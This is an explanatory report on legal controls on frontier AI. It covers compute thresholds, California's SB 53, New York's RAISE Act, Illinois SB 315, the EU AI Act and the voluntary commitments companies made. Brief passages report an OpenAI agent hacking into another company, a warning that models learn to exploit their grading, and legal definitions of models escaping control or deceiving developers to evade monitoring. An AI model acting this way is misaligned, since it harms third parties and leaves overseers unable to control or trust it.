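# Enacted and proposed legal controls on frontier AI development

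## What counts as a legal control on frontier AI?

Legal controls on frontier AI are binding rules that governments place on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. By late 2026 the European Union had adopted such rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois had too. People usually use "AI regulation" to mean both these rules and a much larger number of bills, drafts, executive orders and company promises, but only some of these measures carry penalties for companies that ignore them.

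Legislators are mainly concerned about catastrophes. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The European Union's term, "systemic risk", is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights.

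### Models, weights and computation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The model consists largely of weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts. These numbers determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

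Training a model takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations. Each one is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total is the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

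For most language models a short formula gives the total. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks AI models, explains the steps. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per weight. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per weight per token, so

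C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text comes to

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Many large models use only some of their weights to process each token, and the formula counts only these "active" weights.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The two common thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in California's SB 53. The example model used twelve times the EU threshold but only 20% more than California's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%. With that much tolerance, a developer could honestly estimate this model's compute as above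 or below 10^26 FLOP.

The guidelines also allow compute to be checked from the hardware side, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. At half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about four weeks to train the example model. A run of that size takes planning and a great deal of money, which makes it an attractive target for regulators.

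Sources differ somewhat on which computation belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% when they wrote. They also cite estimates that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. California and the EU both count this later work. The European Commission also counts computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discarded.

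### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger, mostly for practical reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when they are misused or fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after customers have it. They know the compute budget before training, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also leaves small firms alone.

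Compute thresholds measure risk only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a worse one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that the number of operations doesn't indicate how many people will come to depend on a model, and that fixed thresholds become outdated as training becomes more efficient. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's xAI, to February 2025 and projected around 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

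These objections are strong against using compute to decide which safeguards a model needs, but much weaker against using it to decide which developers must report to a regulator. Heim and Koessler defend the second use, with compute as a simple first filter followed by closer tests.

SB 53 narrows the group further with a revenue test, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. This spares start-ups, but revenue does not measure danger. Bommasani and colleagues, writing before the bill passed, cautioned against tests based on company size and pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with very influential models. Combining revenue with compute, as California did, avoids catching large firms that merely use AI, but it does not address small laboratories with dangerous models.

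A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Of the available tests, a capability test comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it can be run only once a model exists.

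### Who makes a rule, and who can undo it

Whether a rule binds anyone depends on the kind of instrument it is.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, in the US normally with the president's or governor's signature | The legislature; a court; for a state statute, also Congress | The penalties in the statute |
| Regulation (agency rule) | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency; the legislature; a court | The penalties in the parent statute |
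| Executive order | A president or governor | The same official or a successor; the legislature; a court | Nothing directly: it instructs officials, who need a statute to penalise a company |
| Company-specific order | An agency, using an existing statute | The agency; a court | Civil or criminal penalties under that statute |
| Code of practice | Drafters working with a regulator; each developer chooses whether to sign | The regulator; for itself, any signatory | Loss of an easier way to prove compliance |
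| Voluntary commitment | The developer | The developer | Bad publicity, unless another law applies |

The EU's AI Act is officially a "regulation", but it belongs in the table's row for statutes because the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it as legislation.

State statutes have their own weakness, which is that federal law can displace them (preemption). Congress can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

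Executive orders can be issued and rescinded quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it has since been rescinded. Order 14409 is milder, inviting developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", a clause that Alston Privacy's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* highlights. Licensing here means a rule that forbids training or releasing a model without the government's prior permission.

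Ten days after that order, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Such a notice is called an is-informed letter, and the department uses it to inform one company that a specified export needs a licence. Lutnick's stated ground was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic suspended access to both models. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. They were the strictest control described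 here and lasted 18 days, and no legislature voted to impose or lift them.

Signing is optional for both codes of practice and voluntary commitments, but a code is tied to legal duties, while a voluntary commitment rests only on the developer's word. Under the AI Act, a developer that declines to sign the code still owes the underlying duties, and the European Commission expects it to prove compliance some other way and to face more requests for information. The best-known voluntary commitment is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. SB 53 notes that the major developers were already publishing these frameworks by choice, though unevenly, and requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. A safety framework can therefore go from a voluntary commitment to a legal duty with little change to its text.

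### The steps from warning to enforcement

News reports often blur the stages between a worry and a penalty. In order, with a real case at each:

1. **Warning.** In 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about the technology, as Bommasani and colleagues recount.
2. **Announced intention.** In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development.
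3. **Draft.** In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal framework appeared, which the law firm Pillsbury described as a temporary preemption of certain state AI laws.
4. **Bill introduced.** On 24 September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a federal AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.
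5. **Bill passed by one chamber.** SB 53 was at this stage in the summer of 2025. The state Senate had passed it, and only on 5 September did the Assembly write in the disclosure duties that made it famous, as an analysis for the California Legislature shows.
6. **Bill passed, then vetoed or signed.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's broader predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.
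7. **Law in force.** The AI Act became part of EU law in August 2024, with its duties on AI models still a year off.
8. **Duty applicable.** Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.
9. **Duty enforced.** The European Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026 and, by Mills's account, sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

A measure is enacted once it is signed or adopted, regardless of when it takes effect. "In force" is less clear. The EU uses the term for laws whose duties may not apply for years. A more useful definition is that the duties are binding now and a breach can be penalized. The AI Act's rules on frontier models met that definition two years after the Act officially entered into force.

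Legal powers also need staff to enforce them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement of the EU AI Act was about to start, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Only a public authority can impose a penalty, so an accusation by a private group does not count as enforcement. In September 2026, for example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, possibly in breach of SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

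### Where in a model's life a rule applies

Rules can apply at five points: the chips, the training run, the developer's own use of the model, its release, and any resulting harm.

At the first point, a government controls or monitors computing power regardless of its use. Order 14110 did so when it required reports on very large computing clusters. At the training stage, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, so notice can be due before training starts. Most public disclosures are due at release. After harm occurs, the controls are lawsuits and duties to report a "critical safety incident", and SB 53's definition of that term determines which events it covers. When an OpenAI agent hacked into another company in the summer of 2026, SB 53 did not cover the episode, according to *California's first AI safety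 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Regulators know least about a model before it exists, so they cannot use a capability test to decide who may begin training. Controls that apply at release have a different weakness.

Suppose the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model never sells it and only uses it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Thieves could still copy the weights, and the model could still misbehave on the company's own network, but a rule that begins at release would never apply. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, not counting loans to outside evaluators, so the developer would never have to publish the transparency report that the law ties to deployment. A separate clause covers internal use by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of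 the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

The AI Act's duties similarly depend on whether a developer places a model "on the market". The European Commission reads the phrase broadly, to include use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether a model that only helps to build its successor meets that test, and the Commission's guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

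## How did warnings turn into calls for law?

Large numbers of researchers and executives began to warn publicly about frontier models in March 2023, before either the AI Act or SB 53 became law. Some asked for specific laws, but governments mostly responded by collecting promises from the companies. A few of those promises later became legal duties.

### The warnings of spring 2023

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. It has about 31,800 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". They also wanted permanent measures, including new regulators,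 tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. These measures include most of the controls that legislators have debated since.

GPT-4 made a poor legal threshold, however. The letter gave no compute figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test from the letter's. An inspector would have struggled to tell which training runs to stop. No government imposed the moratorium.

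On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman wanted Congress to set up an agency that could license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences, according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape.

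Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer, suggesting only that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a weaker control because a developer can go ahead once it has registered, whereas a licensing agency can refuse permission. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023.

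The other two witnesses disagreed about what the law should target. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, before any mass release, and an agency with power to recall models. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as its use in elections, rather than for the technology itself.

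Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared in one 22-word sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists. The statement did not call for any legal measure, so people who disagreed about licensing could easily sign it, but it gave legislators no proposal to turn into a bill.

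By October 2023 the Future of Life Institute had moved closer to Altman's position. With Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, it published the letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which called for three US policies.

### Promises in place of laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. The companies promised to:

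- test major new models for dangerous capabilities, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

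The commitments had no deadline. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt.

Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action." President Biden issued an executive order in October, but Congress did not pass the laws the administration hoped for.

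Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 signatories, agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

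The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower one is possible, because only five companies scored above zero and none of them met more than two of the three indicators.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. Nobody was assigned to monitor them,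 so even a company that kept every promise had no set way to show it.

Governments made their own promises at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their commitments were modest. They agreed to study the risks together and to build "risk-based policies" at home that could differ from country to country. The only date they set was for another meeting in 2024, which took place.

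In a separate, more concrete agreement at Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Under the terms, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France, with thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper this was a conditional version of the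 pause that the open letter had demanded a year earlier, with each company setting its own conditions.

The deadline fell on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Nine months later, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

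Publishing a framework was also easier than writing a rigorous one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were much stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments.

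One of their findings bears directly on the Seoul commitments, though. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. A promise to stop at a threshold means little if outsiders cannot tell when the company has reached it. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company could score 54% by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion, so the frameworks could be much better without any new science.

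### From safety to opportunity, and back

The US government publicly changed course at the Paris summit of February 2025, which was also the deadline for the companies' frameworks. Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", in the words of the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration. A year later in New Delhi, it signed a declaration, along with more than 80 countries, that stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

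Kratsios argued in New Delhi for regulating AI sector by sector and use by use, mostly by updating existing rules. IBM's Montgomery had recommended a similar approach to the Senate in 2023. Washington now favored this approach over the licensing agency Altman had proposed, at least for the time being.

Seven months after the Paris summit, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, the central promise companies had made in Seoul. The EU's code of practice also asks its signatories for a framework. In both places, lawmakers used a document that companies had already agreed to write, which was much easier than creating a licensing system.

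Reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index grades the main developers, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute advocates strict regulation, so its grades are not neutral. But the Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach as long as they explained why in public, and Stelling and colleagues had already noticed commitments weakening without clear justification.

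Officials in Washington became concerned again in 2026, mostly about cyberattacks and national security. Executive Order 14409 and the 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models both came in June. In September, companies signed a White House accord, which was another set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The warnings of November 2026 were blunter than those of 2023. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The same month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe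 to release* (2026), Axios reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

These warnings are more specific about the danger than the 2023 ones, but less specific about the law. Christiano's warning, as reported, includes a time limit and a mechanism, which the one-sentence statement lacked. Neither report centres on a request to legislators, whereas the pause letter included a duration, a fallback and a list of permanent measures. Even the institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence was clearer about what governments should do.

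The comparison is a little unfair, because Altman was answering a senator who had demanded specifics, while the staff in 2026 were mainly arguing about what their own employers should do. They were debating, among other options, whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would also free the companies from having to publish transparency reports under SB 53.

### The case against the warnings

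Critics in 2023 mainly complained that the dangers were speculative, that the warnings served the companies that made them, and that the warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

The first complaint was fair at the time. Nobody could point to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and Altman conceded that existing models did not need licences. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either, and that institutions take time to build. The evidence for the warnings has since grown stronger. An OpenAI agent hacked into another company in 2026, which showed that loss of control was a practical problem. But one break-in still falls far short of extinction, and Christiano's figure of three years is an expert's judgement rather than a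 measurement.

Critics questioned the companies' motives almost immediately. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described Altman's testimony as a "charm offensive" to win light-handed legislation. A licence requirement could protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and tests that a start-up may not be able to. The voluntary commitments attracted similar suspicion. NTD's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and Other Tech Firms Agree to AI Safeguards* quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objecting to "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors".

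Self-interest explains some of the warnings better than others. It fits a chief executive who asks for a licensing agency and then describes it in milder terms in writing. It fits the pause letter less well, since a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI and given its rivals six months to catch up. It also doesn't explain why academics with no company to protect signed the extinction statement. A warning that serves the speaker's interests can still be true. The companies' record on their promises is a better reason for distrust, and it supports the case for binding law.

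The third complaint came partly from researchers whom the pause letter had cited in support. The letter's first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. The paper's listed authors publicly rejected the letter within days, arguing that regulators should deal with the real harms of systems already in use instead of imagined future minds. Montgomery made a milder version of this point to the Senate, warning that a debate over a new agency could slow down regulation of "real risks right now".

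Hendrycks answered that governments need to confront both kinds of risk, and the 2023 documents cover both. The pause letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and the White House commitments address discrimination and privacy as well as biological weapons. Not all of the laws that followed cover both. The EU's rules extend to fundamental rights, but SB 53 is limited to catastrophes, so it would not apply to a model that discriminated against thousands of job applicants.

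## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

New York and Illinois followed California in limiting their laws on frontier developers to catastrophes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds the same core template in all three laws, and long passages match word for word. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, the agency that receives the reports, and a few duties that California's law doesn't include.

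The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 only California's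 is in force.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
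| Registration (large developers) | None | From 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Public report on release of a model | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months by default, since 1 January 2026 | Same interval, from 1 January 2027 | Same interval, from 1 January 2027 |
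| Incident report | Within 15 days, since 1 January 2026 | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027; also to the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff, since 1 January 2026 | None in the act | For safety staff, plus wider cover under another statute, from 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
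| Maximum fine (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Coverage

New York's law originally defined large developers by compute, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. The law exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

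A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report with each new model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

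The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a start-up that hid an incident would break the law in each state without risking the fines in the table.

New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. The harm must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that was already public in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

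The definition of a critical safety incident matters more from day to day, because it decides what a developer must report. All three states list the same events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
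- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list is so short that a developer would not have to report the theft alone of the weights of the world's most capable model until someone was hurt. It also helps explain why, as Pho reported, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agent's break-in at another company. Developers must report a hack that injures nobody only if the damage is catastrophic or the agent also deceived its own developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

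### Disclosure first, with ways to check it

The template owes much to the 2025 California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. They started from the fact that developers know far more than the state does about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. Legislators who write detailed safety rules without that knowledge may target the wrong risks and not find out for years. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that the state make developers disclose more of what they know, and that it have independent ways to check the disclosures. They cited the tobacco and oil industries, whose own researchers had evidence of harm long before the public did.

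They favored whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and an incident reporting system as checks. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, credits the report with a "trust, but verify" approach.

SB 53 includes only some of the verification the report recommended. The report named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as the key instruments for greater transparency. The statute's opening findings repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations. A large developer in California must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it could comply by disclosing that they were not involved. New York's findings also omit the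 sentence on whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act contains neither outside audits nor whistleblower protections.

### How a company's own framework becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mostly risked bad publicity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue them for fines of up to $1 million for each failure to comply.

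The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will apply, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from internal use. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Suppose one developer promises to "take appropriate steps" before releasing a dangerous model, while a second promises to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until two outside laboratories have tested the safeguards. If both then release equally dangerous models without outside tests, the attorney general has a simple case against the second developer but hardly any case against the first. A lawyer would probably advise either company to use the vaguer wording. This is a serious weakness because the frameworks were already vague, as Stelling and colleagues found.

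A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework that covers all ten required subjects. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defense covers only statements, so a company that honestly tried to follow its framework and failed could still be fined, although the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

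New York's wording is stricter. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas in California and Illinois it must describe only how it "approaches" each one. Courts would have to decide how much detail is enough. A company will probably want to publish one framework for all three states, so New York's standard could apply in practice in the other two.

A developer can also legally weaken the promises in its framework. It has 30 days after making a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so for up to a month the public may be reading a framework that the company no longer follows.

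### Registration in New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices and contacts. A private company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. The fee is the developer's share of the state's cost of administering the law.

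This is registration, which Altman offered as an alternative to licensing in his 2023 written testimony. Neither statute lets officials reject a complete filing because they think a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which runs the portal, had announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

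Unlike its counterparts in the other states, DIGIT can write regulations that add reporting or publication duties, such as providing follow-up information after an incident, without going back to the legislature. If the statute's short list of incidents leaves the office poorly informed, it can ask for more information.

### Whistleblowers

California forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

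An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a high standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, to show that it would have done the same thing anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the training team who discovers a problem may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. SB 53 does preserve other employees' rights to report violations under California's general whistleblower law. It is harder for them to claim protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, and many dangers may break none because the technology is so new.

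Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee, but its general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds explicit protection for reporting violations of the new act. The training engineer is therefore better protected in Illinois than in California. The clause meant to keep employees' reports out of public records appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to Section 30 of the act, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of Section 20.

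### The Illinois audit

Illinois partly restores the outside check that California left out by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

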